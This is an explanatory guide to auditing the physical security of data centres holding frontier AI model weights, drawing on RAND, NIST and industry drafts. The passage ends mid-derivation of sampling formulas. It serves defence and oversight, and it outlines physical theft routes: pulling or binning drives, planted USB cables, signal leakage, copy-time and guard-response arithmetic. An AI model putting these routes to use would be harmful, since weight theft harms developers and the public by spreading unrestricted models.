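# Auditing the physical security of data centres that hold frontier AI model weights

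## What is being protected, and what an audit does

In a physical security audit of an AI data centre, someone independent of the site's operators checks that only authorised people can reach the machines, keys and drives that hold a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are at least as capable as the most advanced models of their day.

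Theft is attractive because nearly all of a model's cost comes before the weights exist. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gives an estimate of less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. Prices have changed since, but a thief still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the design the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that a thief can also remove the safety training the developer used to restrict the model.

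Weights are files on particular machines in particular rooms, so an auditor can point to what is being protected. This is harder with the research ideas behind a model, which sit in code, documents and people's heads and which someone can give away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report, deals with those ideas.

### Where the weights sit

Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, a parameter being one learned number, and suppose that each takes up two bytes, a common format:

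1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2.1 × 10¹² bytes ≈ 2.1 terabytes (TB)

The weights take up about 2.1 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary pocket-sized solid-state drive. Copying them at a steady one gigabyte per second takes 35 minutes. Many operators save memory by storing each number in one byte instead of two, which halves both the size and the copying time.

RAND considered the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender, since large files are harder to copy unnoticed. That seems right for theft over a network, where transferring terabytes takes time and shows up in the traffic. Size helps much less against a thief who has physical access to the server.

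The same weights are usually stored in several places. The main copy is on storage servers. To run the model, operators load it into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. No single chip can hold the whole model, and our example needs at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. This memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but drives keep theirs. There are further copies in backups, often in another building, and in the snapshots that engineers save during training. When a drive fails, a technician pulls it from the rack and puts it in a bin to await shredding, and it may well still hold readable data.

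Some copies of the weights are kept outside the data centre. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected the practice to shrink. RAND listed five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs its own copy. The last puts the weights in a building the developer may not control.

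Model weights are only as secure as their least secure copy. In RAND's example, a system has otherwise comprehensive security, but an attacker can still steal the weights from one additional, less secure copy.

### Why a stocktake cannot find a theft

If a vault holds 400 gold bars at the start of the year, and 30 are added and 50 removed during the year, 380 should remain. If the auditor counts 379, a bar is missing. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium, with allowances for measurement error, and call the difference between the expected and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". The method works because stealing the material reduces the amount left behind.

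A thief can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place and unchanged. An inventory would therefore give the same count before and after the theft. Comparing digital fingerprints of the file would not reveal the theft either, because a fingerprint changes only if someone alters the weights.

An auditor should count the drives, badges and keys kept around the weights, because an inventory will show if any are missing. But it won't reveal an intruder who copies the weights onto a drive they brought with them. To detect that, the auditor has to rely on records of what people did, such as who entered the hall, which cabinets they opened and what the machines logged at the time. Unlike a count of gold, these records can look as clean after a skilled theft as they would if nothing had been stolen.

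Unlike recovering a stolen gold bar, recovering a stolen drive does not end the loss, because nobody can show that its holder made no further copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral. An audit of weight security therefore has to focus mostly on prevention and on whether the site would notice an attempt in time to stop it.

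### How physical access leads to loss

RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights and put seven of them under unauthorised physical access:

- direct access to sensitive systems
- planting portable devices
- access to devices in other locations
- evading the access control system
- defeating the physical protection of the hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover

The simplest way to steal the weights is to take a drive from a server or from a bin of drives awaiting destruction. Large storage systems often spread a file over many drives, so a single drive may hold only a fragment, but a technician with a spare drive and a working connection can copy the whole file. Tampering is slower and harder to detect. An intruder who spends a few minutes with a machine can leave behind a part that later gives remote control of it, and RAND noted that a USB cable sold for $180 can do this. A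 planted device can also work without touching the machine, by picking up signals that the electronics leak. Security agencies use the code name TEMPEST for such attacks. An intruder can also steal the metal keys that open cabinets or the cryptographic keys that decrypt data.

If a drive is stolen, encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading the weights, but the key then has to be guarded instead. RAND included some encryption of the weights even at its lowest level of security. A key is commonly 256 bits (32 bytes), about 66 billion times smaller than the 2.1 TB file it protects, and can be written on a slip of paper as 64 characters. Many sites keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses them without releasing them. The auditor then has to ask who can open, reset or replace the HSM.

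A second gap is that accelerators normally compute on decrypted weights, so a readable copy is in memory whenever the model runs. Confidential computing, in which the hardware also protects data during use, would narrow this gap. The experts RAND consulted strongly favoured it, but in mid-2024 RAND still described it as not ready for production.

The likelihood of these physical attacks is still a matter of opinion. RAND asked its experts to score the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5 for different attackers. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their scores for physical access varied widely. RAND also found that protection against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, so physical security and network security cannot substitute for each other.

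### RAND's five security levels

The protection a data centre needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | What the system should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
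| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top such institutions | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

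The levels are cumulative, so a site at SL4 also has every measure from SL1 to SL3. For a physical audit, the step from SL2 to SL3 is probably the most important, because SL3 adds insiders to the threat model. A disgruntled technician, for example, already has a badge for the door that an outsider would have to get past. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

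RAND defined systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but wrote only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. The experts agreed closely about the first two levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND also described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an auditor cannot simply check that each measure is in place.

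In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Its later report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, presents a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models and says builders can use proven technologies for it today if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. That claim is about what can be built, not about existing sites. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below. Her estimate is more than a year old and reflects her own impression from dealing with the companies, which do not publish such ratings.

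### What makes a check an audit

An audit starts from a claim, such as "only people on the approved list can enter the hall". The assessor, who must be independent of the people who made the claim, uses evidence to judge it against written requirements, called criteria. The assessor then reaches a conclusion that someone else can rely on. A site manager's walk through the corridors to check that everything is in order is useful, but it is not an audit because it lacks criteria and an independent assessor.

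The most widely used methods for this come from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (Pillitteri, 2022) gives procedures for checking the controls in NIST's main security catalogue. A control is any safeguard, from a lock to a training course. The current version of this guide is SP 800-53A Revision 5, and NIST has withdrawn Revision 4. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) derives a shorter set of procedures from it for organisations outside government that hold sensitive government information. RAND includes the requirements that this shorter set checks, or an equivalent, among its SL3 measures for protecting weights. Canada's version, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified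 information (ITSP.10.171-01)* (2026), took effect in April 2026.

Ross and Pillitteri divided the work into preparing, planning, carrying out the assessment, and analysing and reporting the results. They called the product an assurance case, a body of evidence organised into an argument that a claim is true. Unlike with an audit, anyone can carry out an assessment using NIST's procedures, including the system's owner and its own security staff, so "assessed under NIST procedures" does not by itself mean that an outsider did the assessing.

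### Examine, interview and test

NIST sorts assessment objects, the things an assessor can look at, into four kinds. Specifications are documents such as policies, plans and floor designs. Mechanisms are safeguards built into hardware or software, such as a badge reader. Activities are things people do to protect the system, such as reviewing the entry log each week. Individuals are the people who follow the specifications, operate the mechanisms or carry out the activities.

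Auditors use three methods. They examine objects and activities, for example by reading a procedure or watching a guard at work. They interview people, singly or in groups. They test a mechanism or activity by exercising it under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. A document shows what the site intended, and an interview shows what staff believe they do or are willing to admit. Only a test shows the control working, and it shows this only for the time of the test.

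Each method has two settings, depth and coverage. Depth is how rigorously the assessor applies the method, and coverage is how many objects, and of which types, the assessor applies it to. For example, an assessor who examines the configuration of only one of sixty badge readers, but does so in detail, applies the method with high depth but low coverage. Both settings use the same grades, which NIST described as "progressing from basic to focused to comprehensive", as quoted in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Guidance for Assessing Compliance with Core Cybersecurity Publication* (2022).

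NIST grades both the depth and the coverage of an examination as basic, focused or comprehensive. For depth, a basic examination is a high-level review based on limited evidence, and a focused one goes into more detail. A comprehensive one uses extensive documentation, including details of how the mechanism works internally. For coverage, a basic examination uses a representative sample of objects. A focused one adds particular objects that the assessor considers especially important, and a comprehensive one also requires the sample to be "sufficiently large".

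Even NIST's highest grade of coverage is a sample. Assessors need not check every door or every entry, and they decide what is sufficient. The organisation that sets the assurance requirements also chooses the grade. Ross and Pillitteri wrote that there is no expected number of methods or objects, and that their lists are a menu to choose from. This flexibility is sensible for most information because it keeps the effort in proportion to the risk. With weights, however, it means that two honest assessors can follow the same guide and do very different amounts of checking, and a reader who sees only "satisfied" cannot tell how much was done.

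### One requirement, three checks at a door

A NIST assessment procedure has two parts. The first is an objective, which breaks a requirement into short "determination statements" that the assessor must find true or not. The second lists what the assessor might examine or test and whom they might interview.

Statement A.03.10.07.a.01 covers entry to the building that houses the system. The site must enforce its access rules at entry and exit points by "verifying individual physical access authorizations before granting access". In the statement's number, "A" marks it as part of an assessment, "03.10.07" is the requirement on physical access control, and "a.01" identifies the part of that requirement. Six other statements under the same requirement cover topics such as visitor escorts, entry logs and the security of keys.

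Suppose the entrance has a badge reader and a guard. To examine these controls, the assessor picks entries from the door log and checks the approved access list to see whether each badge holder had approval at the time of entry. The assessor needs the list's dated history, because a contractor who entered on 3 June but only got a manager's approval on 9 June would still appear on today's list.

In an interview, the assessor asks the guard what happens when the badge reader breaks down or a technician arrives before the paperwork. In a test, the assessor presents two badges at the reader, one that the site has cancelled and one that is valid elsewhere but not at this door. The door should stay shut both times, and the log should record both refusals.

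Now suppose that the log entries all match the list and the door rejects both badges, but the guard explains that when the reader is down he lets in people he recognises. Neither of the other checks could have caught this, because the log does not record these people entering and the reader was working on the day of the test. The statement is false for this door, since the guard could recognise and let in an engineer who lost access yesterday.

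NIST allows two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and this case is "other than satisfied". An assessor also records that finding when there is too little information to decide, for example because the operator will not release the log. This is a good rule for sites that hold weights because it keeps missing evidence from counting in their favour.

If the guard had given a better answer, the finding would have been "satisfied", based on one door, a few badges and the log entries the assessor chose to pull. How far that finding applies to the other doors and the rest of the year depends on the sample size. The finding would also not address the risk from people allowed through the door, any of whom could carry in a drive.

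## Setting the scope and the standard to audit against

Before testing a door, an assessor should know why that door matters and what counts as a pass. The audit plan has to settle both, and mistakes in it are hard to fix later. A careful check of one hall doesn't show whether a backup copy of the weights in another building is secure, and almost any site can meet a vague requirement.

### An example site

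In the invented example used from here on, a developer rents one hall in a colocation data centre, a building where several companies rent space from an operator. The hall's storage servers and accelerators hold the 2.1 TB model described earlier. The operator manages the building, the guards and the badge system, while the developer runs the machines and decides who may enter its hall.

| Item | Number | Who controls it |
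|---|---|---|
| Doors into the hall | 5 | Operator |
| People authorised to enter | 120 | Developer approves them, operator activates their badges |
| Door events a year | 200,000 | Operator keeps the log |
| Visitor entries a year | 4,000 | Developer approves them, operator's reception signs them in |
| Mechanical keys | 60 | Operator issues door keys, developer issues cabinet keys |
| Key custodians | 8 | Developer appoints them |

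A door event is one line in the badge system's log, recording, for example, an accepted badge, a refused badge or a door held open too long. The hall produces about 550 of these a day, along with 11 visitor entries. The 120 authorised people include the operator's technicians and guards as well as the developer's engineers. A key custodian is a named person who holds a physical key, a safe combination, or a card that helps unlock a cryptographic key.

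### Listing every copy and every key

The assessor first asks the engineers where the copies of the weights are. The assessor then checks their answer against records that other people keep for other purposes, such as the drive register, the backup schedule, courier receipts and cloud bills.

Auditors can also look for copies by checking which systems have requested decryption keys. Any system that reads encrypted weights has to obtain a key, so the HSM's log should list these requests. The log can reveal a forgotten server, but not an unencrypted copy on a researcher's laptop or an old backup that nobody has opened since the log began.

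The audit is much easier if the developer has already cut down the number of copies of the weights. RAND (2024) urged developers to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems and to authorise fewer people to use them. It found that few developers did this at the time, though it thought they could within a year. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to keep an internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. If the developer has signed, the assessor can ask for that register and try to find a copy that is missing from it.

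Suppose that for the example site this work finds three places that a plan covering only the hall would have missed: a nightly backup in another of the operator's buildings, a bin of failed drives near the loading dock, and a safe at the developer's office where some custodians keep their cards.

### Drawing the boundary

The assessor next decides which rooms and systems the audit covers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft by the industry task force that works on SL5, gives a helpful rule. Any system with a network path to protected information has to be inside a Red Zone, which is a physically hardened area where people may store or process that information. An office in San Francisco from which researchers can reach the protected network would need the same kind of protection as the data centre.

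Few sites below SL5 could afford to harden every office in this way. But an assessor at any level can use the rule to find rooms that a list of copies of the weights leaves out, by asking which desks someone could reach the weights from.

The rule misses places that give control over the hall but have no network path to the weights. The most important is the server that runs the badge system, because anyone who controls it can give themselves access to all five doors. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises builders of data centres to keep the physical security network separate from the corporate and tenant networks. That is good advice, but it means an assessor who draws the boundary by following the tenant's network will never find the badge server. The boundary for the example site should include that server, the cabinet that holds the mechanical keys, and the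 loading dock.

The plan also has to state what the audit leaves out. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and placing a spy as a job candidate separately from physical attacks. A door check can limit what a bribed technician reaches and record when they entered, but it cannot reveal the bribe. If nobody else is checking how the site vets its staff, the plan should record this as a gap.

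The scope should also state whether the audit covers sabotage. WilmerHale noted that drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. A site at risk of such attacks needs to protect its power and cooling equipment, which matters much less to a thief. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies different building rules depending on whether a site is guarding only against theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage and the theft of research ideas. An audit of weight security can leave out sabotage, as long as its conclusion does not call the site "secure" without qualification.

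If the backup building is out of scope, that exclusion has to appear next to the conclusion too.

### Naming who runs each control

In a rented data hall, at least two parties share responsibility for most physical controls. The developer approves an engineer's entry, the operator's staff activate the badge, and a guard from a third company may stand at the door. WilmerHale advises owners, operators, cloud providers and tenants to divide these duties by contract, and in particular to name who approves access and who preserves evidence after an incident.

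The assessor records the name of one person responsible for each control and asks that person to confirm it. Disagreements are useful findings. If the operator and the developer each believe the other reviews the list of 120 people, probably nobody reviews it.

### What makes a criterion usable

Criteria should be specific enough for two assessors with the same evidence to reach the same finding. Under MW.PSC-1, a physical control in a RAND guide to AI security, a developer admits only authorised staff to areas with sensitive data. The aim is sensible, but an assessor could not use this control to fail a site that has authorised 400 people or last reviewed its access list five years ago.

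The developer also has an incentive to choose criteria it already meets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, argues that auditors should be able to set criteria themselves and not merely confirm the company's chosen approach. In practice, the assessor will usually start from published criteria and add to them.

### The physical controls of NIST SP 800-53

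The most detailed general-purpose set is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, known as SP 800-53, the catalogue for which SP 800-53A supplies the assessment procedures. Its physical controls have the prefix PE, and five of them do most of the work against theft:

- PE-2 requires an approved list of people and a regular review of it.
- PE-3 deals with enforcement at the doors, escorts for visitors, and the care of keys and combinations.
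- PE-6 covers monitoring and the review of access logs.
- PE-8 covers visitor records.
- PE-16 controls what comes into the building and what leaves it.

A separate family, MP, covers drives and other storage media. Much of the rest of the PE family concerns fire, water and power, which an audit focused on theft can mostly leave to others.

Many of these controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. PE-2, for example, leaves open how often the site reviews its access list. If the operator writes "yearly", someone whose project ended in January could stay on the list until a review in December. The assessor and the developer therefore need to agree these values before the audit starts, or the site can choose ones that match what it already does. The example site has only 120 names on its list, so it could easily review them monthly.

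NIST also groups its controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. According to the myctrl.tools listing *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, the high baseline has 370 controls, including numbered enhancements that strengthen basic controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) starting from the high baseline and adding an overlay, which is extra guidance and values fitted to one kind of site. It found that common standards, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, were not designed for AI training sites, although many of their controls still apply there.

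The gaps it identified include leakage of signals from electronic equipment, which standards for unclassified sites rarely address well. It studied only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant, so its analysis does not cover rented halls, where responsibilities are divided.

### RAND's SL3 controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turned the third of RAND's five security levels into a list of 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. The controls address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a developer can put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months.

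RAND did not intend its 2024 security levels as a compliance regime, but an assessor asked whether a site "meets SL3" now has a list to work from. The physical assessment should start with any controls derived from NIST's PE and MP families, because SP 800-53A already has an assessment procedure for each original control. Where RAND has changed the wording, the assessor has to change the determination statements to match.

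The 262 controls are fewer than the 370 in NIST's high baseline, but the totals are a poor guide to which is stricter, because one demanding control on entry to the hall can protect the weights better than ten on paperwork. SL3 is probably the right standard for most developers to audit against today, since Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most were still moving towards it.

### The draft standard for SL5

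The SL5 draft appeared in March 2026 as version 0.1. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing the building and ordering special hardware. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, and Thiergart and colleagues state that a site would need many other controls as well, so a site that met the whole draft could still be well short of SL5.

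The draft's building requirements rely on ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling of these rooms form an unbroken enclosure, with no windows unless safety codes require them and with shielding that keeps radio signals in. The draft replaces "classified information" with "SL5-protected information" and a government clearance with the company's own vetting. It also lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the site, which raises questions about their independence.

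The draft changes three of NIST's physical controls. One limits who may enter a Red Zone without an escort and requires two people to be present, another requires interlocking double doors at every entrance, and the third deals with leaking signals. None of the three is in NIST's high baseline, so a site that has passed an audit against that baseline may have none of these protections. The draft also requires weights that are too large to send out over the restricted network to be moved on encrypted physical media.

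Some requirements are precise enough to test with a stopwatch. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material lies open in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Server racks are not approved containers, so the five-minute limit seems right for a data hall. An intruder copying one gigabyte per second could take 300 gigabytes in five minutes, about a seventh of the example model, or 900 gigabytes in 15 minutes. The limit gives less protection against someone who pulls out a drive and leaves, because that takes only a minute or two.

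Other requirements are still too loose. The draft calls for an "applicable subset" of ICD 705 without specifying which parts that includes. It also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help. An assessor using the draft today should have the site record which subset it chose and why, and should report that choice alongside the result.

### NIST's draft for AI data centres leaves out the building

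*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July as a draft of NIST SP 800-239, analyses threats to what Guo and Tomlinson call the computing environment, meaning the systems that give users access, manage the machines, run the models and store the data. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to "a correlative initiative", so it does not settle the scope or standard for a physical security audit.

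After explaining this limit, Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" and "AI data center computing environment" interchangeably. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to follow NIST's guidance on AI data centre security even if nobody had inspected the site's physical security.

NIST does not appear to have published the companion work by early December 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* described several of NIST's other AI projects that autumn and did not mention it, though a short news article is weak evidence that no such work is under way. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September.

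TS 104 033, a specification for AI computing platforms that the European standards body ETSI published in 2026, has a similar limit. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes requirements for encryption, tamper-resistant logs and the isolation of users who share accelerators, but none for locks, guards or visitors. One of the measures, tying decryption to particular hardware, also helps physical security.

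### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 add

A developer is more likely to have a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate than anything designed for AI. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion requires the company to restrict physical access to its facilities to authorised people. The company designs its own controls to meet this criterion, and the accountant tests those controls, so two companies with clean reports may protect their data halls very differently. A Type 2 report is far more useful here than a Type 1 report because it covers whether the controls worked over a period, as well as their design, while a Type 1 report covers only their design on one date.

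ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, 14 of them physical. A company may leave out any control it can justify as unnecessary, and it records these choices in a statement of applicability. The assessor should read that statement and the scope on the certificate, because a certificate that covers only the head office provides no evidence about the security of a data hall.

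Both can save work on the ordinary parts of an audit, such as checking whether the site has a visitor procedure. Neither was written with a state intelligence service in mind, and the assessor should not accept either as proof that a site meets SL3.

### When the report excludes the operator

When a developer rents data centre space, its SOC 2 report may leave out the operator's controls, which is easy to overlook. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also tests the operator's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the report excludes them and lists the controls that the developer assumes the operator has. For the example site, a carve-out would remove the guards, the badge system and all five doors from the developer's report.

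The assessor then needs the operator's report and should check that it covers this building, that it is a Type 2 report and that its period matches the audit. If the report's period ends on 30 September and the audit takes place in December, there is a gap. Operators often cover such a gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no accountant has tested that statement. The report may also exclude another company, such as the one that supplies the guards. The assessor then has to trace responsibility from company to company until every control on the list has an owner and has been tested.

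The operator's report will normally list duties for its tenants, such as reporting when someone leaves. The assessor checks that the operator's accountant tested each control the developer assumes, and that the developer's procedures include each duty the operator assigns to tenants.

Even when the lists match, the handover between the companies can fail. Suppose an engineer leaves the developer on Friday 6 March. The developer removes her from its own list that day, as its procedure requires, and emails the operator. The operator's office reads the email on Monday and cancels her badge on Tuesday, within the one working day its procedure allows. Both reports would be clean, but her badge could still open the hall for four days after she left.

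To find such cases, the assessor gets the names of former staff from the developer's personnel records and checks when the operator cancelled each person's badge. Neither company's accountant is likely to have done this check, because it needs records from both companies. The contract should set a single time limit, running from the person's departure to the cancellation of their badge.

NIST's new draft does not settle who should close such gaps. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft treats operators, tenants and model owners as jointly responsible for security in shared data centres, but discusses the operators' duties most. This emphasis seems slightly wrong for weights, since the developer has the most to lose and is the only party that knows which racks hold the model.

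### What laws and pledges require

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish plans. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. It does not require an outside audit of the data centre. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, also relies on written safety protocols and reports of serious incidents.

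Signatories to the EU code of practice commit to preventing unauthorised physical access to systems that hold unreleased weights. The measures it lists include regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or devices. The developer can carry out these inspections itself, but an outside assessor can still use them by asking for the dates, the findings and the inspectors' names, and then repeating one inspection to see whether it would have found a planted device.

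The American federal rules on data centres that WilmerHale describes concern foreign investment, certain countries' access to sensitive data, and the export of advanced chips, so an operator could comply with all of them and still let too many people into the data hall.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, as are the ten practices for incidents with AI agents that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October 2026. The National Law Review, in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lists independent external auditors among the recommended measures, but the practices concern AI agents that overstep their instructions, not site security. Voluntary guidance can become binding over time. Wiley's lawyers note that SP 800-53 did so for many government contractors, and they expect that the new draft could end up in contracts too.

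Developers have published little that would fill the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification, but they give the full reports only to those who request them, and the logos on their websites do not show which data halls were visited. Security staff from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft states that this does not mean they endorse all of it. No frontier developer appears to have published an independent audit of the physical security of a named data centre. A developer could safely publish the audit criteria, the dates and the number of sites an assessor visited, although there are good reasons not to publish floor plans.

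### Agreeing access and the level of assurance

The law rarely gives an assessor the right to enter a data centre, so that right usually has to come from contracts. The AI developer can share its own records, but only the operator can give access to the badge system, and an operator with other tenants has reasons to refuse. WilmerHale advises data centre developers to keep audit and testing rights in their supply contracts, along with the right to obtain information from others in the operating chain. A tenant should negotiate similar rights in its lease before it moves any weights into the hall, because it loses most of its bargaining power once it does.

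The access an assessor needs depends on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. These measure how far a reader can trust the audit, whereas RAND's security levels (SLs) measure how strong an attacker the site can resist, so a site with SL4 protection could have an AAL-1 audit.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the example site, the developer might send an extract of the door log, which the assessor checks for unauthorised entries. Someone who wanted to hide an entry could leave it out of the extract.

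AAL-2 requires the assessor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, the assessor might export the 200,000 events directly from the operator's system, choose which ones to examine, and interview guards without a manager in the room. This is a big improvement, especially for physical security, because the assessor no longer depends on the people being audited to select the evidence.

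At AAL-3 the auditor assumes even less, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level feasible yet. They have audits of entire companies in mind, though, and some of the work may already be possible for a single hall. An assessor could, for example, put an independent counter on each of the five doors and compare its count with the log. Ruling out a hidden copy of the weights in another building is much harder, and no amount of access to the hall would achieve it.

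For a hall that holds frontier weights, AAL-2 seems the lowest level worth paying for. The agreement should state that the assessor picks the samples and require both companies to keep all logs until the audit ends. It should also address conflicts of interest, since the developer normally pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, that companies be barred from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and at the companies they audit.

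Access also creates a risk, because by the end of the audit the assessor's files will contain the floor plan, the names of the eight custodians and a list of every weakness found, which is close to what a thief would want. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. For the example site, the plan could require the custodians' names and the safe's location to stay on site, with only a reference number in the assessor's own notes. Like any other visitor, the assessors should also sign in, accept an escort and leave their own devices outside, and their visits should appear in the visitor records they are auditing.

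## Deciding how many records, people and doors to check

An assessor cannot read 200,000 door events, so someone has to decide how many to check. The NIST guide by Ross and Pillitteri sets no number. Security assessors often borrow sample sizes from financial auditors, who have used sampling rules for decades. Samples of that size work well for finding out whether a control fails often, but they are very unlikely to reveal a single theft.

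### How many items financial auditors check

Accountants test a control by checking a sample of the times it operated, and they base the sample size mainly on how often that is. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), compared seven large firms. Six based their sample sizes for controls at least partly on a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and one used no statistical model.

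The review gives the AICPA's suggested sample sizes for weekly, monthly and quarterly controls, and the firms' own range for controls that operate many times a day. Figures for yearly and daily controls are harder to find, so those below come from a practitioner's comment on Audit Assistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?*. This is a weak source, though the daily figure is consistent with the 30 items in Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory*.

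| How often the control operates | Example at a data hall | Items usually checked |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Renewal of the visitor procedure | 1 |
| Every quarter | Count of the mechanical keys | 2 |
| Every month | Review of the access list | 2 to 4 |
| Every week | Review of the door log | 5 to 9 |
| Every day | Guard's check that all doors are shut | 20 to 40 |
| Many times a day | Badge check at a door | 10 to 60 |

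The firms rarely use either end of the 10 to 60 range. They use samples of 10 for low-risk controls and samples of 60 for cases such as an auditor relying on one control alone. Linford & Co, an audit firm, describes the same kind of sampling for SOC 2 reports, so a clean SOC 2 report on a hall's doors may well rest on a few dozen records.

According to Wolters Kluwer, such numbers rest on the belief that a control that worked every time in the sample also worked every time outside it. The company says this often turns out to be false, even in large organisations that appear to have strong controls. It sells audit software, so it has an interest in saying this, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

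### The tolerable rate

Sample sizes this small make sense only if the auditor can accept some failures. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of companies listed in the United States, has the auditor set a tolerable rate in advance. This is the highest share of exceptions at which the control would still pass. The standard suggests a rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support it.

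At the example site, a tolerable rate of 5% would allow 10,000 bad door events a year, 200 bad visitor entries and six people on the access list who should not be there.

The risk of this is limited in accounting because a payment without a manager's signature may still be genuine. The PCAOB notes that control failures normally outnumber the errors they cause in the accounts. The auditor also cares about the total, so a few small errors do not matter.

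Most unauthorised entries to a data hall are harmless. A technician whose approval lapsed last week, for example, has probably come to replace a fan. But one harmful entry causes the same loss even if the other 199,999 do no damage. The assessor should therefore set the tolerable number of unauthorised accesses to weights at zero, rather than setting a tolerable rate. A tolerable rate still suits lesser failings, such as filing visitor forms a day late.

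### The chance of catching an exception

Suppose that a population of N items contains D exceptions, and the assessor draws n items at random without putting any back. The first item drawn is clean with probability (N − D)/N. If it is clean, the next is clean with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the n fractions gives the chance that the whole sample is clean, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of catching at least one exception:

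Chance of catching at least one = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten entries are bad and the assessor draws three, the chance of drawing at least one bad entry is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), or 53%.

When the sample is a small part of a large population, removing one item hardly changes the odds for the next. With p = D/N as the share of exceptions, the formula becomes simpler:

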